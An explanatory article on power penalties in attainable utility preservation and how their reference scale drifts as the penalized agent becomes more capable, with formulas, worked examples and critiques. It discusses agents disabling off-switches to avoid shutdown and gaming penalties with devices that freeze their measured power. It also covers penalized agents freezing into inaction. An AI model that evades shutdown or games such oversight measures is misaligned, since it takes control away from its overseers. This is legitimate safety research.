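# Recalibrating power penalties as the penalized agent becomes more capable

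## What is a power penalty, and why is it divided by a reference quantity?

A power penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when one of its actions changes how much the agent could achieve. The idea comes from research on side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing a goal because its designers forgot to rule it out. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent loses power if it breaks its tools and gains power if it finds a way around its off-switch, and the penalty applies in both cases.

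The best-known scheme of this kind is attainable utility preservation. Alexander Turner proposed it in 2018 in a long online post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, reduced it to a short formula that kept agents from doing damage in a few toy grid worlds. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, still start from nearly the same formula.

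Designers must set two numbers in the formula, a reference quantity that divides the raw penalty and a weight that multiplies the result. They choose both to suit the agent's current capabilities, so a value that works early in training may work badly once the agent improves.

### Agents, rewards and doing nothing

The penalized agent is a reinforcement learning agent. At each step it is in some state of its environment, picks an action from a fixed list, receives a number called the reward, and ends up in a new state. Over many tries it learns to pick the actions that bring in the most reward over time. Later rewards count for slightly less, because a reward k steps away is multiplied k times by a discount factor γ, which is a little below 1. Turner and colleagues use 0.996 as their default.

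To predict how well each action would serve a goal, the agent keeps a Q-value for each state and action. This is the total discounted reward it could expect for that goal if it took the action now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Researchers in this field call it the attainable utility of the goal. The agent's Q-values are not correct at first. After each step, the learning rule moves the old value towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. These learned Q-values are the agent's value estimates.

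The list of actions includes the no-op, written ∅, which means doing nothing for one step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The rest of the world carries on, so conveyor belts keep moving and people keep walking about.

### Why charge for changes in ability?

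Reward functions are easy to get wrong. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robotic factory assistant whose reward contains a mistake. If the mistake sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers can fix the reward and lose very little. If it leads the robot to break expensive equipment, fixing the reward doesn't repair the equipment. Their paper models this process as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it. The aim is to limit the total loss over all rounds, so the agent should remain able to do what the designers eventually ask for.

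Nobody knows in advance what the right goal will be. The proposed workaround is to have the agent preserve its ability to pursue many other goals, in the hope that this also preserves the ability to pursue the right one. These auxiliary goals are used only for measurement, and the agent never pursues them. The gridworld tests used thirty by default, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state of the world.

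The thirty nonsense goals are supposed to offer protection because abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, spilt paint gets in the way of every objective that needs a clean floor. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner gave the example of dying, which ends every ability at once. Turner also admitted having no formal explanation of the link when writing the 2019 paper.

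Penalizing an agent for losing options is intuitive, but penalizing it for gaining them needs more defence, because a more capable agent could presumably serve the right goal better. The penalty counts gains as well as losses so that people can still correct the agent. Suppose the agent predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. Hiding somewhere in the factory would raise its attainable utility for nearly every goal, compared with being off, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a proof that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, so the incentive to avoid shutdown is common. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing every improvement in an agent's abilities also hampers it in making changes that people would welcome.

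When a robot breaks a vase, the loss falls on the vase's owner, yet the penalty measures the robot's prospects. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised this with Turner. Part of the answer was that the robot's prospects are easier to measure, because designers know exactly which actions the robot has, while nobody can list all the actions open to a human. Turner also argued that if people stay able to correct the robot, and the robot stays able to do the right thing, there is a limit to how far people's own prospects can fall. That limit depends on people being able to correct the robot, and Turner agreed that without some control over the agent, it might keep doing a modest version of the wrong thing indefinitely.

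### The formula

In the notation of the 2019 paper, s is the current state, a is the action under consideration, R is the task reward, and Qᵢ is the agent's Q-value for auxiliary goal number i:

```
penalized reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
SCALE(s)      = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)
```

PENALTY is the raw penalty. It adds up, over all the auxiliary goals, the absolute differences between what the agent could achieve after taking the action and what it could achieve after doing nothing for a step (the no-op). SCALE, the reference quantity, is the total the agent could achieve across the auxiliary goals after the no-op.

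Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent's attainable utilities for them would be 4 and 6 after the no-op, and 5 and 6.5 after some action. The changes are 1 and 0.5, so the raw penalty is 1.5. Dividing by the reference, 4 + 6 = 10, gives 0.15. With the paper's default λ of 0.67, the penalty reduces the agent's task reward by about 0.10.

An action that lowered the two figures to 3 and 5.5 would receive the same penalty. Moving them to 5 and 5 would bring a larger penalty, because the gain of 1 and the loss of 1 add up to a raw penalty of 2 instead of canceling out.

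Turner and colleagues say that λ can loosely express how much the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. More concretely, λ is the amount deducted from the task reward when the agent loses every option at once. If an action leaves the agent unable to achieve anything, both figures fall to 0. The raw penalty is then 10, the same as the reference, so the ratio is 1 and the deduction is λ. This happens constantly in the paper's grid worlds, because reaching the goal ends the episode and removes every auxiliary prospect. The agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving and loses λ, which leaves 1 − λ, so reaching the goal is no longer worthwhile once λ is above 1.

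With this reference, the penalty for losses is at most λ, but the penalty for gains has no upper limit. Doubling both attainable utilities gives a penalty of λ, and tripling them gives 2λ.

The reciprocal of λ, called the impact allowance A, is sometimes easier to think with. At λ = 0.67, A is about 1.5, so one unit of task reward is enough to offset the penalty for a ratio of 1.5. In the example, that would cover an action that raised the total from 10 to 25. A smaller λ gives a larger allowance and a bolder agent.

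*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a review of impact regularizers, lists three components that are difficult to choose in practice: the baseline, the measure of deviation from it, and the strength of the penalty. Attainable utility preservation uses the no-op as the baseline, the absolute change in attainable utility as the measure of deviation, and λ as the penalty strength. It also adds a reference quantity, which must be chosen too.

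### Why divide at all?

The units of an auxiliary goal are arbitrary. An agent that gets 1 point for each widget behaves exactly like one that gets 100 points for each widget, or one that gets 1 point for each widget plus a constant number of points at every step. Multiplying the reward by a positive number c and adding a constant b doesn't change the best behaviour, but it does change the Q-values. If the designer of the example agent had written the auxiliary rewards in units a hundred times smaller, the attainable utilities would be 400 and 600 after the no-op and 500 and 650 after the action, and the raw penalty would be 150. Without dividing by a reference quantity, the same λ would then deduct about 100 points instead of 1 for the same action in the same world.

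Dividing by the total of 1,000 brings the ratio back to 0.15, but this solves only half of the problem. If we add a constant b to each auxiliary reward at every step, every Q-value rises by b / (1 − γ). In the original example, with b = 0.04 and γ = 0.996, the increase is 10, so the Q-values become 14 and 16 after the no-op, and 15 and 16.5 after the action. The raw penalty is still 1.5, because the constant cancels when one Q-value is subtracted from another. The reference, however, rises from 10 to 30, so the ratio drops to 0.05. The agent's penalty is now a third of what it was, even though the constant has no bearing on how any agent should behave.

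When the auxiliary rewards are multiplied by c and shifted by b, the raw penalty grows by the factor c and is unaffected by b. The paper shows that the penalized reward is therefore unchanged if the reference is itself a penalty, because the factor c cancels. Turner and colleagues offer designers two references. The first, used in the formula above, is the total attainable utility after the no-op, which requires strictly positive auxiliary rewards so that the sum cannot reach zero. The second is the raw penalty of some mild action, an approach that goes back to the 2018 post, where the mild action was making a single paperclip. Only the second reference guarantees full invariance, and the mild action must have some measurable effect, because otherwise the denominator would be zero.

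Switching between the two references also changes how much a given λ deducts. Suppose the mild action in the example moves the attainable utilities from 4 and 6 to 4.3 and 6.2, a raw penalty of 0.5. The action under consideration then has a ratio of 3, and λ = 0.67 deducts about 2 instead of 0.10. A λ that worked with one reference is therefore no guide to what will work with the other.

The second part of the result is that if the designer multiplies the task reward by c, multiplying λ by c as well keeps the best behaviour the same. This is expected, since λ converts the penalty into units of task reward.

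Some later work omits the reference quantity. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, average the raw changes over the auxiliary goals and multiply by λ directly. Overman and Bayati leave out the scale because they adjust λ anyway. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines its auxiliary utilities to lie between 0 and 1, which fixes the units and keeps the average change in the same range. In the other two papers, the size of the penalty still depends on its units, so λ has to compensate for them.

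### Compared with what?

The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, a baseline deliberately chosen from three options. In this literature, a baseline is used to measure impact and does not set a standard of good performance, a distinction that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes explicit.

The starting-state baseline compares the current state with the state when the agent was deployed. It works in a world where only the agent causes change. In any other world, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant where a dish is on its way to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

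The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt that will carry it over the edge. Without the agent, the vase would break, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can therefore earn the reward with the smallest penalty by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward, and then putting the vase back on the belt. This is usually called offsetting.

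Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares acting now with not acting now, starting from its current state. It is penalized for rescuing the vase once, at the same step at which it collects the reward. After that, the intact vase is part of the status quo. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Turner and colleagues adopted this baseline for those reasons, and also because it lets people react to what the agent has done and makes their reaction part of the new default.

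The worst problem with comparing an action to a no-op is how it handles delayed effects. Suppose a switch will turn the agent off unless the agent disables it within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, because the no-op's Q-value assumes the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal optimally from the next step on. The raw penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250. The paper's remedy is to use a model of the environment to compare acting and then waiting several steps with waiting the whole time.

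Looking ahead does not work in every case. In the AXRP interview, Filan brought up an agent that opens a door on its way out, after which the wind will wreck the room unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the wrecked room is the default, so closing the door counts as an impact. Turner observed that looking ahead makes this worse, since the agent is then penalized for opening the door and again for closing it. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash at almost any moment. Compared with that default, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. Some environments have no real no-op, because every available action rules out some options.

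### Where the numbers come from

Apart from λ, the deduction is made entirely of Q-values. It accounts for vases, paint or off-switches only through what the agent expects to be able to do about them. The 4, 6, 5 and 6.5 in the example are all the agent's own estimates. The same is true of the mild-action reference, because the penalty of a mild action is also a difference between Q-values.

In their proofs, Turner and colleagues compute both the penalty and the scale from Q-values that the agent is still learning, and in their 2020 follow-up they call the learned Q-function "a stand-in for the optimal" one. They prove that the penalized reward converges with probability 1, given finitely many states and actions, enough exploration and a suitable schedule of learning rates. The invariance result also applies to the converged values. Neither theorem covers the deductions an agent faces before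 convergence, when its estimates may be far from correct, or an agent that acquires new actions after its designers have fixed λ.

In the example, the agent estimates its values for the two auxiliary goals as 4 and 6 after doing nothing. If it later finds a better way to reach either goal, those estimates will change, and its estimates for the action may change too. The penalty for the action can then rise or fall even though the action and the world around the agent have not changed.

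## What happens to the penalty when the agent gets better at reaching goals?

Drift is any change in the penalty for the same action that comes from a change in the agent. As the agent improves, the ratio of the raw penalty to the reference can stay the same, fall or rise. The outcome depends mostly on which of the agent's abilities has improved and how much room its goals leave for further gains.

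### When the ratio stays the same

In the earlier example, the agent's attainable utilities for two auxiliary goals are 4 and 6 after the no-op, and 5 and 6.5 after some action. If the agent learns to work ten times as fast, and utility on both goals is proportional to output, these become 40 and 60 after the no-op, and 50 and 65 after the action. The raw penalty is now 15 and the reference is 100, so the ratio is still 0.15. At λ = 0.67 the scaled penalty is still about 0.10, although the action now adds 15 units to what the agent could achieve instead of 1.5.

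The division was meant to stop the choice of units from changing the penalty. A tenfold increase in the agent's real output multiplies its Q-values by ten, exactly as a change of units would, so the division cancels both.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the designers care about. A 15% rise in funds means $150 to someone with $1,000 and $150 million to a company with $1 billion. A figure of 0.15 is right in both cases if the designers want to limit proportional growth, but it is misleading if they worry about what the agent could do with its gains.

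### When the ratio shrinks

Many goals have a maximum attainable utility. In the gridworld tests, each auxiliary goal gave a reward between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ at 0.996 an agent's total discounted reward could not exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 250, however skilled it became. Dividing by 250 puts attainable utility on a scale from 0 to 1.

In 2020 Turner used one such goal, the survival goal from the off-switch example, as a simple stand-in for power. On this scale, its attainable utility is roughly the share of the future during which the agent can expect to stay on, with the near future counting for more. Suppose that agents at three levels of capability each take an action that improves this figure:

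| After the no-op | After the action | Gain | Gain ÷ no-op value | Gain ÷ distance to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.9 |

When the penalty is measured against the no-op value, as is usual, and λ is 0.67, the three agents' penalties are about 0.54, 0.07 and 0.006. No gain could raise the most capable agent's penalty much higher, because it has only 0.01 left to gain. Its losses are penalized as heavily as ever, and an action that got it switched off for good would still incur the full λ.

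Turner argued that the steps with smaller penalties may be the dangerous ones. An agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by making itself more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. After these easy gains, each further gain takes more resources, and getting from 0.9 to 0.99 probably involves taking power away from people. Turner also suspected that a superintelligent agent would lose very little attainable utility even if people confined it to a sealed computer. If so, its measured power might hardly change unless someone switched it off.

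This intuition about how agents make their last gains fits survival better than some other goals. For example, an agent that has to keep a room at 20 degrees might get from 0.99 to 0.999 by buying a better thermostat.

Turner also conceded that the denominator lowers the penalty as the agent becomes more powerful. In the table, though, the denominator has a smaller effect than the shrinking gain. It only doubles between the first row and the last, while the gain shrinks by a factor of about 44, so the penalties would fall from 0.4 to 0.009 even without any division. The denominator matters more when there is no ceiling. If an action adds 1.5 to the total for any agent that takes it, the ratio falls from 0.15 to 0.015 as the agent's reference grows from 10 to 100.

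*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does not use the division and avoids part of the problem in another way. One of its auxiliary utilities is the probability that someone could shut the agent down within a set number of steps, assuming the agent does nothing in the meantime. This probability depends on the agent's beliefs about the world but not on its skill at reaching goals.

Learning can also lower the penalty for a particular action, even though the action itself stays the same. In the off-switch example, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Suppose a beginner has not yet learned that it could still disable the switch one step later. It expects almost no value after a no-op, say 1, so the penalty ratio for disabling the switch is 249. Once it learns that it can wait, its no-op value rises to 249 and the ratio falls to 1/249, or about 0.004.

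### When the ratio grows

Getting better at foreseeing the consequences of its actions also tends to increase an agent's penalty. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) observe that everything an AI does or fails to do physically changes the whole future a little. Their first measure of impact describes the world by billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates the probability of each combination of values if it were switched on and if it had never been switched on. The penalty is the largest difference between the two probabilities.

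Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate the difficulty with an example of a very close election. The AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and so votes for Alice instead of Bob, which decides the result. They think this should still count as low impact, because many trivial things could have swung such an election. They therefore consider only changes that the AI could predict in advance. A footnote adds that the AI's limitations help here, because if it has trouble predicting something, its two probabilities will probably be close together.

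The same footnote implies that a better forecaster gets less of this help. An AI that can't predict the voter might put Alice's chances at 50% with either breakfast, for an impact of 0. An AI that could trace the effect of the apricots would put her chances at 100% with one breakfast and 0% with the other, so serving the same fruit would have an impact of 1, the largest possible.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans, describes how better forecasting can make a penalized agent stop acting. Many real environments are chaotic, so small disturbances grow into large differences. An agent that can forecast these differences in detail, for example with a powerful physics engine, finds that nearly every action leads far from the baseline, so the safest way to avoid the penalty is to do nothing. The designers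 can lower the penalty weight λ until the agent acts again, but it may then cause real damage, because the penalty doesn't separate damage from harmless chaotic change.

How much this matters depends on which actions set off the chaos. An agent that never fires its weapons loses little from a heavy penalty on firing, but a heavy penalty on moving around would leave it unable to do much of anything.

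Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe an extreme case in which an AI works out that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, and that this will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. An AI too weak to do the calculation would leave the orbits out of its penalty.

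Lindner and co-authors reject keeping the agent ignorant as a remedy, since an agent needs to predict consequences to avoid harmful ones. They also discuss describing the world more coarsely, as a shop might forecast total demand instead of modelling each customer. The benefit is limited because chaotic effects can be large enough to show up in coarse features such as the weather. An advanced system might also do better by changing its own description of the world, and the designers would then no longer control how detailed it is.

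They prefer to compare probabilities averaged over every disturbance that doesn't come from the agent, instead of comparing one specific future with another, but in 2021 they knew of no concrete implementation. The idea seems sound for an agent that treats the weather as random. If the agent forecasts very well, the designers would have to specify which disturbances to average over even though the agent could predict them.

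These arguments apply most directly to penalties on the state of the world. They apply less to attainable utility penalties, because rearranging air molecules rarely changes what an agent can achieve, and a skilled agent can work around most small disturbances. Still, Turner and colleagues found that ordinary movement drew a substantial penalty when they set γ low, because the auxiliary Q-values then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings.

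Finer estimates could have a similar effect. Suppose a crude agent estimates its two attainable utilities at 4 and 6 whether or not it takes a step across the room, while a more precise one expects 4.3 and 5.6 after the step. The total barely changes, but the absolute differences add up to 0.7, which gives a ratio of 0.07. At λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.047 per step, so 22 such steps would outweigh a task reward of 1.

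### Dividing by the disadvantage of inaction

Turner's 2020 repair addresses the shrinking penalty. It assumes an agent so capable that it can immediately find the best plan for any goal. It starts from the usual penalty, with survival as the only auxiliary goal.

A sufficiently clever agent could get around the penalty by building a machine that watches its behaviour and, whenever the agent seems to be pursuing the survival goal, restricts it to the prospects it had originally. The agent's attainable utility for survival would then stay constant however much power it gained for its real task.

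Turner's answer was to replace the auxiliary goal with the agent's own task reward, R. An agent gains power in order to do better at its task, so it can't keep the gain without it showing up in this measure. The agent is maximizing R minus the penalty, but because the penalty is never negative, this can't exceed the attainable utility for R. Limiting the agent's ability to collect R therefore also limits its ability to collect penalized reward.

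This version penalizes the agent for doing its task, because Q(s, a) includes the immediate reward from the action. Turner therefore dropped the immediate reward and compared the average V of the next state after the action with the average V of the next state after a no-op, where V(s) is the most task reward the agent could collect from state s. The penalty no longer limits how much reward the agent collects in a single step, which is safe only if grabbing reward greedily in one step is safe.

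Turner next changed the denominator from the value of doing nothing to the disadvantage of doing nothing, V(s) − Q(s, ∅). This is the amount the agent would lose by wasting one step. If it is zero, doing nothing is the best choice, so the agent does nothing.

Finally, Turner stopped penalizing losses. An agent lowers its prospects when it uses up a one-off reward or chooses a cautious plan over the most lucrative one, and the designers have no reason to discourage either. The result is:

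```
          max( average V(next state after a) − average V(next state after ∅), 0 )
λ  ×  ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                              V(s) − Q(s, ∅)
```

Suppose the no-op value is 0.98, the best attainable value is 0.99, and the best action brings no immediate reward. If we ignore discounting over a single step, taking that action instead of doing nothing gains 0.01. Dividing this gain by the no-op value gives a penalty of about 0.01λ, while dividing it by the disadvantage, which is also 0.01, gives λ, about a hundred times as much. With the second divisor, an action that secured half of the difference would get a penalty of half of λ.

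The last column of the earlier table is calculated the same way, using the ceiling as the best attainable value, and its ratios stay between 0.8 and 0.9. The new ratio measures how far an action goes from idleness towards the best possible play, so it no longer shrinks as the agent nears its ceiling. It can still drift, because a newly found option may change both the numerator and the denominator.

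Turner tested the formula on Correction, a level of the gridworld tests built on the off-switch example. With the original one-step penalty, the agent disabled the switch and went on to the goal whenever the penalty weight λ was 1 or less. With the new formula, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less, so it accepts shutdown over a much wider range of weights.

That result is weak evidence that the agent is useful. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent on this level cannot both leave the switch alone and reach the goal, so the best possible outcome is an unfinished task. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

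### A charge for every useful step

Other researchers objected to the proposal soon after Turner published it, and the most damaging objection follows from the formula itself. Suppose that reward depends only on the agent's current state and that some action is always better than doing nothing. The best action and the no-op then bring the same reward at the current step, so the disadvantage of inaction is γ times the difference in the numerator, and the ratio for the best action is 1/γ, or about 1.004. This holds at every step of the best plan for any task. Watering the plants and seizing a power station both incur a penalty of about λ per step, provided that each is the best available way of getting reward.

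One critic concluded that the method had more in common with satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good-enough result, than with measuring power. The calculation also suggests that the threshold of 0.125 came from the length of the route to the goal. A reward of 1 offsets eight steps of penalty at 0.125 each, which would fit a route of eight or nine steps. On a longer route, the agent would give up at a lower λ.

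Even with a constant denominator, the penalty still doesn't measure power. In a world where the no-op changes nothing, the penalties add up to a penalty on V(s) in every state the agent visits. This penalizes the agent for being well placed to do its task, whether or not it has gained any power over anyone.

Critics also doubted that an agent's prospects for its own task are a good proxy for power. If an agent's prospects improve at once for many random auxiliary goals that it isn't pursuing, it has probably gained something generally useful, such as money or freedom from its off-switch. Its own task gives a poorer signal. A perfect planner in a predictable world knows from the start how much reward it will collect, so its expectation stays the same even if it gains power along the way.

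Limiting the agent's success at its own goal may not protect people with different goals. Suppose a laboratory AI is rewarded for designing new viruses. If one escaped and caused a pandemic, the AI's prospects of designing more viruses might not improve, in which case it would receive no penalty. But it would be penalized for reading a biology textbook, because that would help it design viruses.

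Turner conceded that the new formula would be a poor way to prevent ordinary side effects such as broken vases. The formula was meant for superintelligent agents, which Turner expected to avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over them. Turner thought the main danger from such agents was a bid for power, and random auxiliary goals would not prevent one if the agent could find a device that held its scores on those goals constant. The critic who gave the virus example was not convinced that power was the main danger, since pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change can happen without anyone taking over the world.

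This stems from a disagreement about whether "do the task without becoming better able to do it" is a clear instruction. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. A critic asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel that produced fewer defects. Turner thought these were good questions but left them for later.

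The formula penalizes the agent for any action that improves its prospects compared with waiting. If the agent earns reward only for finished paperclips, it receives a penalty of λ for moving its arm towards the wire. When someone worried that the agent would therefore never move, Turner replied that an agent maximizes the discounted total of its rewards and may accept several unrewarded steps for a larger reward later.

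The penalty favours short plans. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 per step by repeating a trivial action that leaves its prospects unchanged, and so isn't penalized, or a reward of 10 at the end of a five-step plan. Ignoring discounting, the penalty is about λ for each of the plan's first four steps, so the agent prefers the trivial action once λ exceeds 1.25. Turner acknowledged that the formula penalizes an agent for moving towards its objective, and later came to think that penalizing average gains across several auxiliary goals gives more sensible incentives.

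Critics expected adjusting λ to produce either an agent that does nothing or one that simply optimizes its reward. The Correction level can't settle this, since it has no outcome in which the agent both does its task and leaves the switch alone. One critic proposed an environment with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate, it puts the strawberry on the plate and takes over the world, or it does nothing. The rescaled penalty would pass if some value of λ produced the first outcome. The strawberry comes from an older thought experiment in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Naiff and Goel use that thought experiment to define their subject.

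By the AXRP interview in September 2021, Turner was less hopeful about limiting the impact of very capable systems, even with a penalty that worked. Turner imagined a dial that sets how much impact an AI may have. Any company that found its AI too restricted to compete would be tempted to turn the dial up a little, and with many companies deciding independently, Turner expected one of them to turn it too far.

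## Can the effect of one small action serve as a lasting unit?

When designers divide by the total attainable utility after a no-op, a very capable agent's gains shrink towards zero while the reference hardly changes. A reference that shrank along with the gains would avoid this. Turner proposed one such reference in the 2018 post, the effect of making a single paperclip, two years before suggesting the disadvantage of inaction as a divisor.

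### The paperclip and the budget

Turner, who posted on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, thought designers had little hope of working out a sensible scale for themselves. Instead, they would build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. The agent works out the penalty for sending the signal as it would for any other action, and the result is the impact unit. The designers then choose a whole number N and grant the agent a budget of N units:

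```
penalized utility of a plan = task utility − sum over its actions of PENALTY / (N × impact unit)
```

The impact unit is the reference quantity here, and N is the impact allowance A, so λ is 1/N. In the 2018 scheme N is also a hard limit. Task utility lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty, so an agent does better by staying idle than by taking an action whose penalty exceeds N units, which would deduct more than 1. Penalties for past actions also count against new plans until the end of a long period, for which Turner suggested a hundred years. Without that rule, an agent could start every plan with the full allowance.

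Turner worked through small examples with a unit of 0.5 and N = 1. In one, the agent's task is to paint a square, and it has four equally weighted auxiliary goals: the square is painted, the square is unpainted, the agent is in a closet, and the agent is outside it. Knocking over the paint rules out one of the four, so the penalty is 0.25, or half a unit. The agent earns 1 and loses 0.5, so it goes ahead. In another, the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that a person will switch it off. Disabling the switch would preserve its ability to achieve its goals in those cases, so the penalty is 0.95, or 1.9 units. That is over budget, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

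One reader objected that the paperclip sets the scale of the penalties but not of the rewards. Turner answered that task utility has an upper limit of 1. That fixes the units, but designers still have to guess N. If a useful plan typically earns 0.01 instead of 1, the agent needs a budget a hundred times larger to carry it out.

### The safeguards

A larger unit loosens the budget, so Turner added rules meant to keep the unit no larger than the impact of making a paperclip. The agent estimates the unit afresh at every step. In case making a paperclip has an unusually large effect, the designers can pick 50 similar actions and use the smallest non-zero penalty among them. They can also keep the smallest non-zero value found at any step so far.

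The agent might also try to enlarge the unit, for example by making the device waste energy. Any action that the agent expects to raise the unit therefore incurs a penalty of 1.01, which is more than any plan can earn.

If the unit is zero, every action except the no-op incurs the 1.01 penalty, and the designers can take the agent offline. This rule covers an agent that is certain to be shut down soon whatever it does. Its long-term penalties would all be zero because it has no long-term prospects to change, so without the rule it could do as it liked in its last hours.

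In their gridworld tests, Turner and colleagues divided by the no-op total instead, so the tests give no evidence about how the unit behaves while an agent learns. Simple arithmetic gives some idea of that behavior.

### A growing agent

Suppose the unit is 0.001 and an action has a penalty of 0.05, or 50 units. The agent then improves, and all its penalties grow tenfold. If it re-estimates the unit, the action's penalty is 0.5 / 0.01, which is still 50 units. If it keeps the smallest past unit, the penalty is 0.5 / 0.001, or 500 units. With a budget of 100 units, the agent could take the action in the first case but never in the second.

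| Change in the agent | Penalty of the action | Current unit | Cost with the current unit | Cost with the smallest unit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 50 |
| Both grow tenfold | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 500 |
| Both shrink tenfold | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the unit grows | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 50 |
| Only the unit shrinks | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 500 | 500 |

Turner wanted to use the smallest past value so that the unit would match the agent's current circumstances. This works only while the unit is falling, because when it rises, the budget stays tied to a value from the agent's past.

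In his post, Turner imagined giving the agent a solar system's worth of computing hardware and argued that its budget would stay the same because the agent continually recalculates the unit. If penalties grow with capability, this holds when the agent uses only the latest unit, but not when it keeps the smallest unit so far, as he recommends. In the example, the budget would then be ten times tighter.

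If penalties shrink as the agent gains resources, the two rules agree and the claim survives. Turner's limiting case suggests that they do shrink. An agent with perfect control over every particle could reverse anything, so making a paperclip would incur no penalty and the unit would be zero. For the three agents near a ceiling of 1 in the earlier table, suppose the energy for one paperclip sets each agent back by 0.1% of its distance to the ceiling. The units are then 0.0005, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and the penalties for the three agents' gains are 800, 900 and 900 units. This is as steady as dividing by the disadvantage of inaction, and it doesn't impose a penalty of λ on every useful step.

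An agent that learns from scratch is a harder case. If its value estimates all start near zero, the differences between them will too, so its first estimates of the unit will be tiny. Keeping the minimum would then leave the trained agent with a unit measured when it knew almost nothing. Designers could avoid this by starting the record after training, but the same problem would recur on a smaller scale whenever the agent learned something that raised all its penalties.

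The minimum also gives the agent a reason to act sooner. Turner argued that re-estimating would not make the agent's plans inconsistent over time, because an agent never expects to revise its model in any particular direction. That is true of each estimate, but the smallest estimate so far can only go down. Suppose the unit is 0.001 now and the next estimate is equally likely to be 0.0005 or 0.0015. The average estimate is unchanged, but the action's penalty of 0.05 is 50 units now and, on average, 75 at the next step.

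An agent's effects can grow even if its budget stays constant. Turner expected the agent with the solar system's computers to make several times as many paperclips, because it would find more efficient ways of using its budget. If it learned to make a paperclip with a tenth of the energy and the reference device stayed the same, a budget of 100 units would cover roughly 1,000 paperclips. If someone then upgraded the device to the new method, the unit would shrink to a tenth of its size and the budget would cover about 100 paperclips again.

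Finer control can instead make the penalty stricter. When an agent splits one large action into smaller ones, the total penalty can rise but can't fall, because gains and losses that would cancel within the large action now count separately. Making the paperclip is still a single action, so the unit doesn't grow with the total. Crossing a room might incur a penalty of 20 units as one action and 40 as ten small steps, so an agent with a faster controller would have a stricter budget for the same walk. Turner mentioned this as reassurance that penalties wouldn't become too lenient, and later reported a tentative reformulation in which the total would be the same however the agent divided its actions.

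### One estimate that is too small

Suppose the budget is 100 units and the true unit is 0.001, so the agent can incur a total penalty of 0.1. At one step, an error sets the unit to 0.000001. If the agent keeps the smallest value, its total allowance permanently falls to 0.0001. An action with a penalty of 0.05 now uses 50,000 units, and making one paperclip uses 1,000, which is ten times the whole budget, so the agent can do almost nothing. If the agent instead re-estimated the unit at each step, the error would last for only one step.

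Such errors needn't be rare. Suppose there is a single auxiliary goal, and the estimates follow a bell curve centered on 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0005. About one estimate in 4,600 would then be at least a thousand times too small. With 50 reference actions and independent errors, that would happen about once every 90 steps. Using 50 actions protects against an estimate that is too large, but it also gives the agent 50 chances per step to find one that is too small. The risk is much lower with many auxiliary goals, because the errors would have to reduce all of the differences to nearly zero at once.

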